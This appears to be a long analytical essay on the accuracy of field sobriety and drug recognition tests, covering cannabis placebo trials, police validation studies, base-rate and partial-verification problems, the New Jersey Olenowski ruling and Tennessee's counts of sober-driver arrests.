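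An officer gave each volunteer five tests about 70 minutes after the volunteer had smoked. Two were the walk-and-turn and the one-leg stand. In the other three, the volunteer touched finger to nose, tried to turn both eyes inward toward an approaching object, and stood still while estimating when 30 seconds had passed. The 11 officers were all instructors in drug recognition, the highest level of training, so inexperience can't explain their mistakes. Neither the officers nor the volunteers knew what each cigarette contained. Each officer decided from the tests whether the volunteer was impaired, and separately guessed whether the cigarette had contained THC.

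| | THC | Placebo | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged impaired | 98 | 31 | 129 |
| Judged not impaired | 23 | 32 | 55 |
| All | 121 | 63 | 184 |

The officers judged 81.0 percent of the THC group impaired, but also 49.2 percent of the placebo group. Of the 129 people they judged impaired, 76 percent had taken THC, only ten percentage points more than the 66 percent of all volunteers who had taken it. If 10 percent of the people tested had taken THC, a judgment of impairment would raise the odds that a person had taken it from 1:9 to about 1.65:9, so about 15 percent of those judged impaired would have taken it.

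A stricter rule wouldn't have helped much, because the two groups overlapped too much for a change of threshold to separate them. Flagging only people who reached the usual cut-off on both the walk-and-turn and the one-leg stand would have cut the false alarm rate to 28 percent, but also the sensitivity to 48 percent. At a 10 percent base rate, the predictive value would be about 16 percent.

Some of the signs did not help identify who had been given THC. Eyelid tremors appeared in 79 percent of each group during the standing test, and pupil size didn't differ significantly. The THC group was better than the placebo group at estimating when 30 seconds had passed. Swaying while standing on one leg was more informative, though 56 percent of the placebo group did it too, compared with 84 percent of the THC group.

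The officers thought that 99 percent of the people they judged impaired had taken THC, but only 76 percent had. They knew that the researchers had screened out people with other drugs in their systems or significant illnesses, so cannabis must have seemed the obvious explanation for a bad performance. But they also knew that many volunteers would get a placebo, and they seem to have overlooked the possibility that a healthy, sober person might do badly.

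The guess could also have come first and influenced the verdict. The officers strongly believed that 23 people had smoked the placebo, and they judged none of them impaired. Marcotte and colleagues suggest confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as supporting what one already believes. Because the same officer made both judgments, the trial can't show which one influenced the other.

Nobody knows why so many of the placebo group failed. Those who failed and those who passed had similar histories of cannabis use, similar traces of THC in their blood and similar scores on a driving simulator. The researchers found no sign of a lingering effect from earlier cannabis use. Other experiments produced very different false alarm rates, and several that Marcotte and colleagues cite found less than 10 percent. Those studies didn't use trained officers, and in some of them the volunteers had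 already practiced the tests. Practice may matter, because failures in the San Diego placebo group became less common each time the officers repeated the tests.

A chemical test could remove many of these false alarms. In *Driving Under the Influence of Cannabis*, Fitzgerald, Umlauf and colleagues (2023) report that no placebo smokers were classed as impaired when the classification required both a failed roadside test and at least 2 nanograms of THC per milliliter of saliva. The saliva test works well as a second step because being clumsy doesn't affect the amount of THC in a person's saliva. But it only confirms that a driver has taken cannabis, and they may still have been fit to drive.

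### Taking a drug and driving badly are different things

*Exposure* means that a person has taken a drug, and *impairment* means that the person's abilities are reduced. Under the California legal standard that Marcotte and colleagues quote, a driver is impaired if they can no longer drive with the caution of a sober person. Experimenters who give out the drug know who was exposed, but they have to measure impairment separately. Which of an officer's verdicts count as mistakes depends on whether they are compared with exposure or with impairment.

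BAC and impairment are linked closely enough that lawmakers could set a legal limit for alcohol. Even so, Tharp and colleagues acknowledged that there is no single BAC at which everyone becomes impaired. They used breath readings as their standard because nothing more objective was available. The link is much weaker for cannabis. Marcotte and colleagues write that the concentration of THC in the blood doesn't correlate with driving performance, and that regular users can test positive for days, long after any impairment has gone.

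The San Diego volunteers also drove a simulator for about 25 minutes at a time. Of the 180 with usable results, 68 counted as impaired drivers. The officers had flagged 80.9 percent of these, but also 72 of the 112 people who drove acceptably, a specificity of only 35.7 percent. It follows that 43 percent of the flagged people drove badly, compared with 38 percent of everyone tested, so by this measure the officers' verdict was almost no help in identifying impaired drivers. The one-leg stand alone did slightly better, since half of the 90 people who reached its usual cut-off had driven badly.

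A simulator isn't a perfect standard either. Some people drive badly without having taken anything, and the simulator sessions took place before and after the roadside tests, not during them. *Effects of recent cannabis consumption on eye-tracking and pupillometry* also points out that there is no single gold standard for impairment.

In the 1977 alcohol study, Burns and Moskowitz had 97 of their volunteers follow a moving dot on a screen while watching for a number to light up, a crude imitation of driving. Performance on the three standard tests accounted for about a third of the variation in performance on this task, nearly all of it from the walk-and-turn and the one-leg stand. The eye test was the best single guide to BAC, but it added almost nothing once the other two were included, so it may be a poor guide to driving ability.

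Gilman, Schmitt and colleagues (2022), in *Identification of ∆9-tetrahydrocannabinol (THC) impairment using functional brain imaging*, also separated exposure from impairment. They gave regular cannabis users THC capsules on one day and a placebo on another, mainly to test a brain scanner. A drug recognition officer judged 64.5 percent of participants impaired after THC and 21.6 percent after the placebo. The researchers counted someone as impaired only if both the clinicians' ratings and a formula based on heart rate and self-reported high indicated impairment.

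The people who met that standard had taken an average of 35.6 milligrams of THC. Those whom both methods put in the "not clearly impaired" group had taken practically the same dose, 34.8 milligrams. The officer flagged 83 percent of the first group and 39 percent of the second. The verdict therefore partly followed the clinical ratings, but the officer still flagged more people who had taken THC without clear impairment than people who had taken a placebo. Nobody in this study drove, so it doesn't show whether the people who felt high and had a racing heart would have driven dangerously.

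The table presents the main results in comparable form. The last two columns give the predictive value in the experiment and what it would be if 10 percent of the people tested were in the state being tested for.

| Experiment and reference standard | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Predictive value in the experiment | At a 10 percent base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 alcohol study, BAC of 0.10 or above (arrest decisions) | 84% | 27% | 53% | 26% |
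| 1981 alcohol study, BAC of 0.10 or above (BAC estimates) | 64% | 12% | 68% | 37% |
| Brain-imaging study, THC or placebo | 65% | 22% | 77% | 25% |
| San Diego trial, THC or placebo | 81% | 49% | 76% | 15% |
| San Diego trial, driving simulator | 81% | 64% | 43% | 12% |

The reference standard also affects what counts as a miss. *A placebo-controlled study to assess Standardized Field Sobriety Tests performance* (Bosker, Theunissen and colleagues, 2012) tested 20 heavy cannabis users in the Netherlands. Two hours after smoking THC, 30 percent failed at least two of the three standard tests, compared with 16 percent on an earlier day without the experimental dose. If the aim is to detect exposure, the tests missed 70 percent of these people. But a separate analysis of the same experiment found that THC alone didn't impair their thinking and reactions, probably because they had developed a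 tolerance, so many of the apparent misses may have correctly indicated that the person wasn't impaired.

The Dutch volunteers also took THC with alcohol. The failure rate was 21 percent with the smaller amount of alcohol (average BAC about 0.04 percent) and 44 percent with the larger (about 0.05 percent). With so few people, the drop to 21 percent is probably due to chance. The alcohol had a placebo control, but the comparison without fresh cannabis came from a separate day, and the volunteers had THC in their blood that day too.

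Other missed cases are harder to excuse. Bosker and colleagues cite their own earlier experiment, in which synthetic THC impaired driving on a real road about as much as a BAC above 0.08 percent, but the standard tests didn't detect the impairment. The tests came some time after the drive, so part of the effect may have worn off.

New trials have had similar results. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *New Research Shows Risks of Combining Cannabis Edibles and Alcohol* (2026) reports that the combination impaired simulated driving more, and for longer, than either drug alone. But the roadside test results differed from placebo only when people had drunk enough alcohol to reach a BAC of 0.08 percent. The trial had 25 participants, according to HealthDay, and a larger one might have detected a smaller effect on the tests. Tory Spindle, who led the research, says in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Interactive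 Effect of Alcohol and Cannabis on Impaired Driving* (2026) that cannabis plus a BAC of about 0.05 percent can impair people more than 0.08 percent alone, so a breath test would put some impaired drivers under the limit.

A blood test for THC might also miss people impaired by edibles. Le Foll, Matheson and colleagues found that edibles worsened simulated driving even at a low dose, even though THC levels in the blood stayed below 5 nanograms per milliliter, a common legal limit, at every dose (AJMC, 2026). Regular smokers, by contrast, can have THC in their blood without being impaired.

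### What officers normally have to go on

Defenders of the tests reply that the San Diego officers had less evidence than usual. They didn't interview the person at the roadside, carry out the full twelve-step drug recognition evaluation or see the person drive. Marcotte and colleagues agree that the officers' verdicts weren't final decisions about impairment. The trial therefore can't give the error rate of real cannabis arrests.

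The reply is fair, but it supports the whole procedure more than the tests themselves. Suppose a driver's weaving and confused answers have already made it 50 percent likely that he has taken THC. With the San Diego error rates, failing the tests would raise that to 62 percent and passing would lower it to 27 percent. Most of the evidence against a driver who failed would still be the weaving and the answers. The tests would be more useful for clearing people, if officers were willing to change their minds after a good performance.

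These figures also hold only if the earlier evidence doesn't affect how the officer scores the tests. It could at the roadside, because an officer who has smelled cannabis in the car may attribute a stumble to the drug. The San Diego researchers kept the simulator results from the officers for this reason.

Talking to people doesn't guarantee good judgment either. The officers in the 1981 study asked the volunteers how much they had drunk and checked their breath for alcohol, and they still "arrested" 11 percent of the placebo group. The review *Recognising intoxication in healthcare* describes an experiment by Brick and Carpenter in which 42 police officers watched videos of people who had been drinking. Even at BACs of 0.15 to 0.16 percent, the officers recognized intoxication only 56 percent of the time. They couldn't smell anyone's breath or ask questions, so the result suggests that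 appearance alone is a weak guide.

The other main objection is that the San Diego trial left out the eye test, partly to save time and partly because drug recognition experts told the researchers that THC was unlikely to affect it. The objection is strong for alcohol, because the eye test was the best single measure in 1977 and only 2 percent of the sober volunteers in the study by Yoshizuka and colleagues failed it. It would be a mistake to use the 49 percent from San Diego as the full battery's false alarm rate when an officer is looking for alcohol.

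For cannabis, the eye test would probably have made less difference. None of the Dutch volunteers failed it on the baseline day, and only 15 percent failed it after smoking THC, so requiring a failed eye test would have prevented false alarms mainly because it would have flagged so few people. The officer in the brain-imaging study used the eye test and still judged participants impaired in more than a fifth of the placebo sessions. That is less than half the San Diego rate, but the eye test may not be the reason, because the studies also differed in how people took the drug and which other tests they performed. Marcotte and colleagues think the full twelve-step evaluation might be more informative and call for controlled studies of it.

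## Police field studies and the New Jersey court review

On the street, officers can also smell a driver's breath, ask questions and consider how the car was moving. Three studies in the 1990s measured how often American officers judged drivers correctly when they had all of this evidence. In *Traffic Safety Facts*, NHTSA cites all three in support of the standard roadside tests and repeats the best-known result, 91 percent accuracy. Marcelline Burns, who had helped develop the tests in the 1970s, was an author of each study.

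### Colorado, Florida and San Diego

In *A Colorado Validation Study of the Standardized Field Sobriety Test (SFST) Battery*, Burns and Anderson (1995) sent trained observers out with the police to collect breath samples from drivers whom officers let go. Thirty-one officers from six agencies gave the standard tests and then arrested or released each driver. The observer asked released drivers for a voluntary sample and told them that if the reading was high, they would get a ride and would face arrest only if they tried to drive away. Observers attended 125 of the 305 stops. Colorado had a lesser offense for drivers above 0.05 percent and a more serious one from 0.10 percent, so Burns and Anderson counted an arrest as correct if the driver's BAC was above 0.05.

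Burns and Dioquino, in *A Florida Validation Study*, used much the same design in Pinellas County in the summer of 1997. The limit was 0.08 percent, and the eight sheriff's deputies were all drunk-driving instructors. Of 379 records, the researchers left out 13 in which the driver refused every roadside test and 53 in which the deputy used extra tests, such as touching finger to nose. Another 57 drivers refused a breath test, which left 256. Burns and Dioquino suggest that deputies may have turned to extra tests when a driver was hard to judge, so leaving out the 53 may have made the deputies look more accurate. Among the excluded drivers with a known BAC, 89.5 percent of arrests were correct, compared with 95.6 percent in the main analysis.

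In San Diego, Stuster and Burns worked with seven officers from the city's alcohol enforcement unit and used no observers, so the officer who estimated a driver's BAC also took the breath sample. Only one of the 298 drivers refused every kind of chemical test. Stuster and Burns counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 0.08 percent as the measured BAC. They describe the estimates as decisions to arrest, but the officers estimated that 234 drivers were at or above 0.08 percent and arrested only 217.

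The table covers only drivers with a measured BAC. A flag means an arrest in the Colorado and Florida studies, and an estimated BAC of 0.08 percent or more in the San Diego study.

| | Colorado | Florida | San Diego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the limit, flagged | 163 | 197 | 210 |
| Under the limit, flagged | 12 | 9 | 24 |
| Over the limit, not flagged | 21 | 9 | 4 |
| Under the limit, not flagged | 38 | 41 | 59 |
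| Base rate | 79% | 80% | 72% |
| Sensitivity | 89% | 96% | 98% |
| Specificity | 76% | 82% | 71% |
| Predictive value | 93% | 96% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 86% | 93% | 91% |

Between 90 and 96 percent of the drivers the officers flagged were over the limit, but the officers also flagged 18 to 29 percent of the drivers who were under it. These mistakes barely affect the predictive value because the studies included so few drivers under the limit, 50 in each of the first two and 83 in San Diego. Both sides in a courtroom can quote the San Diego study accurately, because the 24 drivers flagged by mistake were 10 percent of all flagged drivers and 29 percent of all drivers under the limit.

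### What produced the 91 percent

If the San Diego officers had declared every driver over the limit, they would have been right 72 percent of the time. Many of the drivers were also very drunk. The average BAC, including the sober drivers, was 0.122 percent, about one and a half times the limit.

In *Statistical Evaluation of Standardized Field Sobriety Tests*, Hlastala, Polissar and Oberman (2005) reanalyzed the raw data, which they obtained through a freedom of information request. (Hlastala is a physiologist, Polissar a statistician and Oberman a trial lawyer.) They sorted the drivers by measured BAC and calculated the officers' accuracy in groups of 21 consecutive drivers, moving up one driver at a time. The officers were right about everyone above 0.12 percent. Below 0.04 percent, they were generally right at least 80 percent of the time. Between 0.06 and 0.08 percent, their accuracy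 fell to between 30 and 60 percent.

Hlastala and colleagues also calculated the accuracy that Stuster and Burns's method would have given for the same drivers under different legal limits. It would have been 93.9 percent with a limit of 0.04 percent, and 99.3 percent with a limit of 0.01 percent. Almost everyone tested would have been over the limit, so the officers would have had very little chance of being wrong, even though they were no better at their job.

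For drivers between 0.07 and 0.09 percent, specificity was only 36 percent. The percentages that Hlastala and colleagues publish for this range are consistent with a group of 36 drivers, 14 of whom were under the limit. Nine of those 14 were flagged. With so few drivers, the true specificity could easily be 20 or 60 percent.

Six of the 24 drivers whom San Diego officers wrongly placed over the limit had a BAC below 0.05 percent, and one was at 0.02. These mistakes are harder to excuse than errors near the limit, where any test makes most of its mistakes and a driver at 0.078 percent is hardly safer than one at 0.082.

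Stuster and Burns suggest that the accuracy was as high as 94 percent, after reclassifying ten of the 24 mistaken flags as correct. Nine of these drivers had readings from 0.07 to just under 0.08 percent, which is within the breath testers' margin of error, and the tenth was a juvenile who could not legally drive with any alcohol. But the margin of error should apply in both directions, and correcting only the errors that count against the officers is bound to raise the score. Going by the same percentages, the officers also flagged about 21 drivers with readings from 0.08 to 0.09 percent, and some of those may have been under the limit.

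The study's claim about lower BACs is weaker still. Stuster and Burns report 80 percent accuracy in telling drivers above 0.04 percent from those below it, and the two-clue cut-off for the eye test relies on this study. For this result, they count 83 drivers whom officers estimated to be under 0.08 percent, but their main count is 63. There were also 83 drivers whose *measured* BAC was under 0.08 percent, so the researchers may have mixed up the two groups. The 80 percent figure is weak evidence until the discrepancy is explained.

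### Who had a breath tester

If officers already know a driver's BAC, their accuracy in estimating it doesn't show that the roadside tests work. Burns and Anderson wrote in the Colorado report that some officers in a 1983 field study had access to portable breath testers, so they might have known the BAC before deciding. In the Colorado and Florida studies, only the observers had the devices.

In San Diego, every officer carried a breath tester. As safeguards, officers signed a promise to follow the procedure and wrote down the times of the estimate and the breath test, and a researcher sometimes rode with them. Because the same officer wrote down both times, Stuster and Burns overstate when they write that recording them ensured that the readings didn't influence the estimates.

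Hlastala and colleagues tested whether the officers' estimates reflected anything besides the scores on the three tests. A formula that predicted each driver's BAC from the scores alone accounted for 56 percent of the variation in BAC, and adding the officer's estimate raised this to 76 percent. The officers therefore knew something that the scores didn't capture. It could have been the reading on the breath tester, but it could equally have been slurred speech, the smell of alcohol or an admission of drinking. Stuster and Burns had told the officers that they could take appearance and speech into account.

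Widespread cheating seems unlikely. One officer wrote down an estimate of 0.12 percent for a driver whose reading was 0.043 percent, which the officer would hardly have done after seeing the reading. The results from the other two states are also no worse than San Diego's. A flag multiplied the odds that a driver was over the limit by 3.4 in San Diego, 3.7 in Colorado and 5.3 in Florida, where the deputies had no devices to consult.

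The formula does suggest that the 91 percent measures the officers and not the three tests. Stuster and Burns give separate counts for each test's cut-off, and these are much less flattering:

| San Diego | Sensitivity | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Eye test, four or more clues | 98% | 37% |
| Walk-and-turn, two or more clues | 92% | 53% |
| One-leg stand, two or more clues | 92% | 41% |
| Officer's estimate, 0.08 percent or more | 98% | 29% |

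The officers did better than any single cut-off because they didn't apply the cut-offs mechanically. In Florida, 23 of the 33 correctly released drivers who had taken the walk-and-turn had made enough mistakes to reach its cut-off. The deputies probably allowed for age, weight or a bad knee, or trusted the eye test more. Discretion also led them to miss some correct arrests, as seven of the nine drivers they wrongly released had shown at least four clues on the eye test.

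Hlastala and colleagues calculated that an officer would need more than about 17 of the 18 possible clues to be 95 percent sure, from the scores alone, that a driver is over 0.08 percent. The three official cut-offs add up to eight clues. A machine that applied those cut-offs to the same signs, without an officer's other information, would have the false alarm rates in the first three rows of the table. The validation studies therefore do not support automating the cut-offs alone.

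### Drivers already under suspicion

Burns and Dioquino answer complaints about unrepresentative samples by noting that officers don't give these tests to everybody. They accept that drunk drivers undoubtedly passed through Pinellas County unnoticed during the study, and that deputies may have stopped others without recognizing their condition. They argue that those drivers matter for judging drunk-driving enforcement as a whole, but that a study of the roadside tests should cover the people who take them.

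This is a good answer to the question they were asking. Researchers should evaluate a test on the people it is for, and a specialist officer working at night near bars meets mostly drunk drivers. In Colorado, officers made more than 80 percent of the stops because of how the car was moving, and 97 percent of the stops took place in darkness. For such an officer, a predictive value of 90 percent or more is probably about right.

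But the suspicion did much of the work. In San Diego, 72 percent of the drivers were over the limit before anyone counted a clue, and a flag raised that to 90 percent. An officer who asks every driver at a noon checkpoint to take the tests has no such head start. If the San Diego sensitivity and false alarm rate stayed the same, the results for 1,000 drivers would be:

| Base rate | Correct flags | False flags | Predictive value |
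|---|---|---|---|
| 72% (as in the study) | 707 | 81 | 90% |
| 50% | 491 | 145 | 77% |
| 30% | 294 | 202 | 59% |
| 10% | 98 | 260 | 27% |
| 3% (random stops at night) | 29 | 280 | 9% |
| 2% (NHTSA's average for all drivers) | 20 | 283 | 6% |

The lower rows are rough estimates because the error rates wouldn't stay the same. Most of the San Diego drivers who were under the limit had been drinking, and people who have drunk nothing should do better. But even if officers wrongly flagged only 20 percent of drivers under the limit, the predictive value at a base rate of 2 percent would be only 9 percent. That 20 percent is about the worst error rate that Hlastala and colleagues usually found at blood alcohol levels below 0.04 percent. Sensitivity would probably fall as well, because drivers who attract an officer's attention tend to be drunker than those who don't.

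Burns and Anderson themselves asked whether the high BACs in Colorado might mean that the tests are reliable only for very drunk drivers, and conceded that their data couldn't fully answer the question. The San Diego re-analysis suggests that this is largely true.

The authors' defense holds for an officer's second look at a suspicious driver, but not for a system that watches everyone. A developer who cited "91 percent accurate" in support of a camera that scores all passing traffic would be using a figure from a group in which nearly three in four people were drunk.

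### The drivers nobody tests

The three studies at least tried to measure the drivers whom officers cleared, while ordinary police records include no such measurements. Suppose officers stop 1,000 drivers, 200 of them impaired. They flag 180 of the impaired drivers and 80 of the 800 sober ones, and only flagged drivers take a chemical test.

| | Impaired | Sober | In the police record |
|---|---|---|---|
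| Flagged and tested | 180 | 80 | 260 tests, 180 confirmed |
| Released without a test | 20 | 720 | no result |

The record shows that tests confirmed 69 percent of the flags, but it omits the 20 impaired drivers the officers missed. It would look the same if they had missed 200, although their sensitivity would then be 47 percent instead of 90 percent. Statisticians call this *partial verification* because the reference standard covers only part of the group, and the result of the test under evaluation determines which part.

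Testing a few of the released drivers can make matters worse if the analyst isn't careful. Suppose one in ten of them gives a sample, which adds two impaired drivers and 72 sober ones to the record. Among drivers with a test result, sensitivity now appears to be 180 out of 182, or 99 percent, and specificity 72 out of 152, or 47 percent, when both are really 90 percent. The record overstates sensitivity and understates specificity because it includes every flagged driver but only a tenth of the released ones. Analysts can correct for this if they know how the tested drivers were chosen.

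In Colorado, Burns and Anderson also had no breath sample from 46 of the 105 drivers whom officers released, because seven refused and 39 met no observer. If all 46 were over the limit, the sensitivity would be 71 percent instead of 89. If none were, the specificity would be 88 percent instead of 76. Burns and Anderson assumed that 36 percent of the 46 were over the limit, the same share as among the released drivers who were tested. They also assumed that three drug arrests were correct and that the 22 arrested drivers who refused a breath test were all over the limit. On those assumptions, sensitivity falls to 83 percent and specificity rises to 85 percent.

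The assumption about the 22 refusals is plausible, since a driver who expects to fail has the most reason to refuse. But Burns and Anderson support it partly by noting that these drivers did badly on the walk-and-turn, which is circular in a study of whether people who do badly on that test are drunk.

In the Colorado study, officers released 66 of 125 drivers (53 percent) when an observer was present, but only 39 of 180 (22 percent) when no observer was. Perhaps the observers mostly rode with agencies that released more drivers, or perhaps officers were more willing to release drivers when a breath test would follow. Officers working alone may also not have filed all the paperwork for drivers they released, although they signed a certificate saying that they had. Releases may be missing from the Florida data too. Observers attended only 64 percent of the stops, yet the main analysis lists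 every driver without a BAC as having refused a breath test, and none as having been released by a deputy without an observer present. If releases are missing from either study, the error rates in the first table are wrong by an unknown amount.

Partial verification also affects what officers believe about their own skill. Burns and Dioquino argue that experienced officers would be very unlikely to keep relying on tests that repeatedly misled them. This is reasonable for wrongful arrests, which the breath test at the station soon exposes, but nothing similar exposes wrongful releases. An officer in the invented example would see about seven in ten flags confirmed and no evidence of any misses, whether there were 20 or 200.

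### Field studies of drug recognition

Evidence on the twelve-step drug recognition evaluation is thinner and harder to interpret. Its supporters rely most on three studies: a laboratory experiment by Bigelow and colleagues (1985), a field evaluation of the Los Angeles police procedure by Compton (1986), and a study of Arizona evaluations by Adler and Burns (1994). Hernandez and Menzel, in *Brief of Amici Curiae National College for DUI Defense*, point out that police training manuals cite all three, although none appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. The two lawyers were writing as advocates for a defense lawyers' organization and the New Jersey State Bar Association.

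They draw on a critical review by Kane (2013) of the methods used in these three studies. According to their summary, the researchers didn't describe how evaluators got from the signs they recorded to their opinions, so nobody could repeat the work to see whether the same signs produced the same opinion. This matters more for drug recognition than for the standard roadside tests, which have fixed cut-offs. A drug recognition evaluator combines pulse, pupil size, muscle tone, balance and many other signs into one judgment, and several of these have only a broad normal range or no scoring rule.

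In a field study, it is also difficult to tell which evidence led to a correct opinion. The evaluator interviews the arresting officer at the second step, hears about any drugs or pipes in the car, and later asks the driver what he has taken. If the driver admits to taking sleeping pills and the laboratory finds them, the evaluator was right, but that is little evidence that anyone can recognize sleeping pills from a person's eyes. An AI system that had only the physical signs couldn't be expected to match the evaluator's record.

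Hernandez and Menzel also cite studies with much lower scores. In a 1996 laboratory experiment by Heishman and colleagues, evaluators who blamed a drug other than alcohol were right 44 percent of the time. In a 2005 study by Shinar and Schechtman, 43 percent of opinions were correct, a result described in the brief as worse than a coin toss. That comparison is unfair if the evaluators had to name the kind of drug a person had taken, as the study's title suggests. There are seven categories, so random guesses would usually be right far less than 43 percent of the time. The remaining 57 percent is the share of opinions that were wrong. One of the defense experts implied that it was a false alarm rate, but it includes cases in which the person had taken a different drug from the one named.

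### State v. Olenowski

These arguments all came up in a New Jersey case. Police arrested Michael Olenowski twice in 2015 for driving under the influence of drugs, and each time a drug recognition evaluator concluded that he was impaired. A municipal court convicted him on both charges. On appeal, the state's Supreme Court had to decide whether judges should let such evaluators testify as experts. It appointed a retired judge, Joseph Lisa, as special master to hear the scientific evidence.

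Lisa heard 16 witnesses over 42 days and produced a 332-page report in August 2022. In its opening, reposted by the law firm Kenneth Vercammen & Associates (2022), he acknowledged that the limits of the studies, especially the early ones, had not received enough emphasis. He still concluded that the relevant scientific community generally accepted the method as reliable, which was the legal test at the time. In February 2023 the court adopted a stricter test modeled on *Daubert*, a 1993 US Supreme Court ruling. Under it, judges consider whether a method has been tested and peer reviewed, how often it is wrong, what standards govern its use, and whether scientists accept it. Lisa reconsidered the evidence under this test and reached the same conclusion.

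The closest thing to a direct measurement came from New Jersey evaluations from 2017 and 2018, which the experts compared with toxicology reports. Enrique Schisterman, one of the statisticians, calculated a sensitivity of 82.5 to 92.5 percent, depending on which side's version of the data he used and how he treated missing results. His specificity estimates ranged from 2.5 to 72.1 percent. At the lowest estimate, evaluators flag nearly everyone, while at the highest they do about as well as the San Diego officers did with alcohol.

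The range is so wide partly because 27 percent of the toxicology reports were missing. Schisterman filled the gaps by *multiple imputation*, which replaces each missing result with several plausible guesses based on the other data and checks how much the answer varies. Brian Martin, another statistician, said 27 percent was far above the 5 percent analysts usually consider safe to fill in. The missing results also weren't a random selection, and drivers in New Jersey can refuse to give a urine sample. The missing results affect specificity most because it is calculated from the drug-free drivers, and there were so few of them. In a group of only about 100, changing ten results moves specificity by about ten percentage points.

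Of 105 drivers with negative toxicology, evaluators flagged 80, or 76 percent. Martin similarly estimated that evaluators would arrest eight in ten unimpaired drivers. Neal Adams, an ophthalmologist who testified for the defense, estimated the specificity at between 2 and 22 percent, but also agreed that up to 40 percent of people with negative urine samples might face arrest. These figures all come from the same brief but are hard to reconcile.

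None of these figures is a false alarm rate for ordinary drivers, because another officer had already arrested the people being evaluated, and a breath test had usually failed to explain their condition. If evaluators seldom sought urine from drivers they cleared, then most of the correct clearances are missing and 76 percent is too high, for the same reason that specificity was too low in the invented example. Schisterman similarly said that the selection of drivers inflated sensitivity and deflated specificity. He was confident only in the sensitivity, and even that confidence depended on treating the presence of a drug as impairment.

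Urine testing is an imperfect reference standard. It can miss a drug that has already left the body, a new drug that the laboratory doesn't look for, or an amount below the laboratory's cut-off, so some of the 80 may have been correct flags. A positive test doesn't establish impairment either. The evidence supports the conclusion that evaluators flag most drug users who reach them, but nobody knows how many drug-free drivers they also flag.

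Sabatino (2023), in *State v. Michael Olenowski*, wrote for a majority of five that the testimony was reliable enough to admit. He found the evidence on testing and false positives "largely inconclusive", because the sample of stopped drivers was so skewed, but held that this shouldn't exclude the method automatically. In his view, standardization, about two dozen studies and decades of use in all 50 states outweighed the gap. He also recognized a real risk of confirmation bias in the more subjective steps, and the majority set four conditions:

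- An evaluator may testify only that the signs were "consistent with" certain categories of drug, not that drugs caused the driver's impairment.
- The state must make a reasonable attempt to get a toxicology report, preferably from blood, unless it has a good reason for not doing so. Otherwise the judge must exclude the evaluator's opinion.
- The defense must have a fair opportunity to challenge the evaluator and present its own evidence.
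- A committee should consider standard instructions to help juries understand this kind of evidence.

Justice Pierre-Louis, joined by Chief Justice Rabner, dissented and would have excluded the testimony. She argued that the court had adopted the new test to focus on testing, peer review and error rates, then played down the parts of it that the method couldn't satisfy. She thought judges should determine whether a technique has a sufficient scientific basis, not devise safeguards to keep it in use when it can't withstand scrutiny.

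The dissent is more convincing on the scientific question. Long and widespread use is weak evidence of accuracy when the people using a method rarely learn about their mistakes. The majority replies on practical grounds that the officer's opinion is only one piece of evidence and that drugged drivers would be harder to convict without it. Those may be good reasons to let a jury hear the opinion, but they don't establish how much weight the jury should give it.

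The "consistent with" rule stops evaluators from claiming too much, but a sign can be consistent with drug use and just as common without it, like the eyelid tremors in the 2023 cannabis trial. To weigh an evaluator's opinion, a juror would need to know how often evaluators give the same opinion about people who have taken no drugs. The 42 days of testimony did not establish that rate.

The toxicology requirement is more useful because it adds independent evidence. In New Jersey, the laboratory result arrives weeks after the evaluator has written down an opinion, so it can't influence that opinion. But the duty to seek a sample applies only when the evaluator concludes that the signs point to drugs. Drivers whom evaluators clear can still go home untested, so future records will have the same gap as the 2017 and 2018 data.

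The court vacated Olenowski's convictions about three years after his death (Axel, 2024). An appeals court soon reconsidered Michael Rowek's impaired-driving conviction in light of the ruling and reversed it, according to an opinion published by New Jersey Courts. A broader holding, also published by New Jersey Courts, came in the case of Jonathan Carambot, whom a court had convicted because officers without drug recognition training thought he looked impaired. Under that holding, the state needs some independent evidence beyond what ordinary witnesses observed to prove that drugs impaired a driver.

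## Sober people who get flagged: arrest records, illness and disability

Police records rarely identify drunk drivers whom officers let go, so mistakes are easier to find among arrested drivers, whose laboratory results can show that they were sober. Tennessee has started counting arrests of sober drivers. The Tennessee Bureau of Investigation, which runs the state's crime laboratory, found 2,547 impaired-driving arrests from 2017 through 2024 in which blood tests detected neither alcohol nor drugs, according to Carscoops' *They Said It Was Hundreds, But Tennessee Now Admits To Thousands*. The 419 arrests in 2024 were the highest annual total.

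### Tennessee's count

The bureau's first count was far too low. In 2024 it told a lawmaker there were 609 cases from 2017 to 2023. A state law signed in May 2025 then required a yearly report covering only the most recent year with complete data, according to Plural's *DUI Offenses* (2025). While preparing the first report, laboratory staff realized that the earlier search had missed cases. In a statement quoted in Jalopnik's *'Sober DUI' Arrests 4x Higher Than Previously Reported*, the bureau explained that its systems had never really tracked such results.

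Some published figures conflict. Subtracting 419 from 2,547 leaves 2,128 arrests for 2017 to 2023, but SlashGear's *State Admits 'Sober DUI' Arrests Are Far More Common Than Claimed* gives 2,218, probably because somebody swapped two digits. SlashGear also cites 1,883 for 2024 from the bureau's online dashboard, more than four times the number in the bureau's report, without explaining the difference.

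The trend is uncertain too. 3B Media's *State Sees Dramatic Rise in 'Sober DUI' Arrests* (2026) compares the 419 arrests in 2024 with 45 in 2023. The 45 appears to come from the old undercount, which averaged 87 a year. The corrected count averages 304 a year for 2017 to 2023, so arrests were high in 2024 but probably did not rise ninefold.

The 419 cases were about 2.5 percent of nearly 17,000 blood samples, according to NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee DUI arrests questioned after hundreds test zero for alcohol*. Carscoops describes the 2.5 percent as a share of all impaired-driving arrests, but SlashGear reports 20,959 of those for the year, which would make the share 2.0 percent. Neither percentage covers every case. The bureau doesn't administer breath tests, and NewsNation's *Hundreds arrested for DUI in Tennessee despite negative blood alcohol tests* reports that Nashville's city police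 have their own laboratory, so their cases are missing.

The Tennessee Highway Patrol made 190 of the 419 arrests. 3B Media doesn't give each agency's total arrests, so we can't tell from this whether the patrol's troopers are less accurate than other officers. Figures for individual troopers are more suggestive. The Autopian's *Tennessee State Troopers Have Arrested Thousands Of Sober People For Drunk Driving* reports that 41 of trooper Asa Pearl's arrests from 2021 to 2024 ended in dismissal. In eight of these, the driver's blood contained no alcohol or drugs. In another 14, it contained no drugs and some alcohol, but less than the legal limit. The state's count would include the eight but not the 14.

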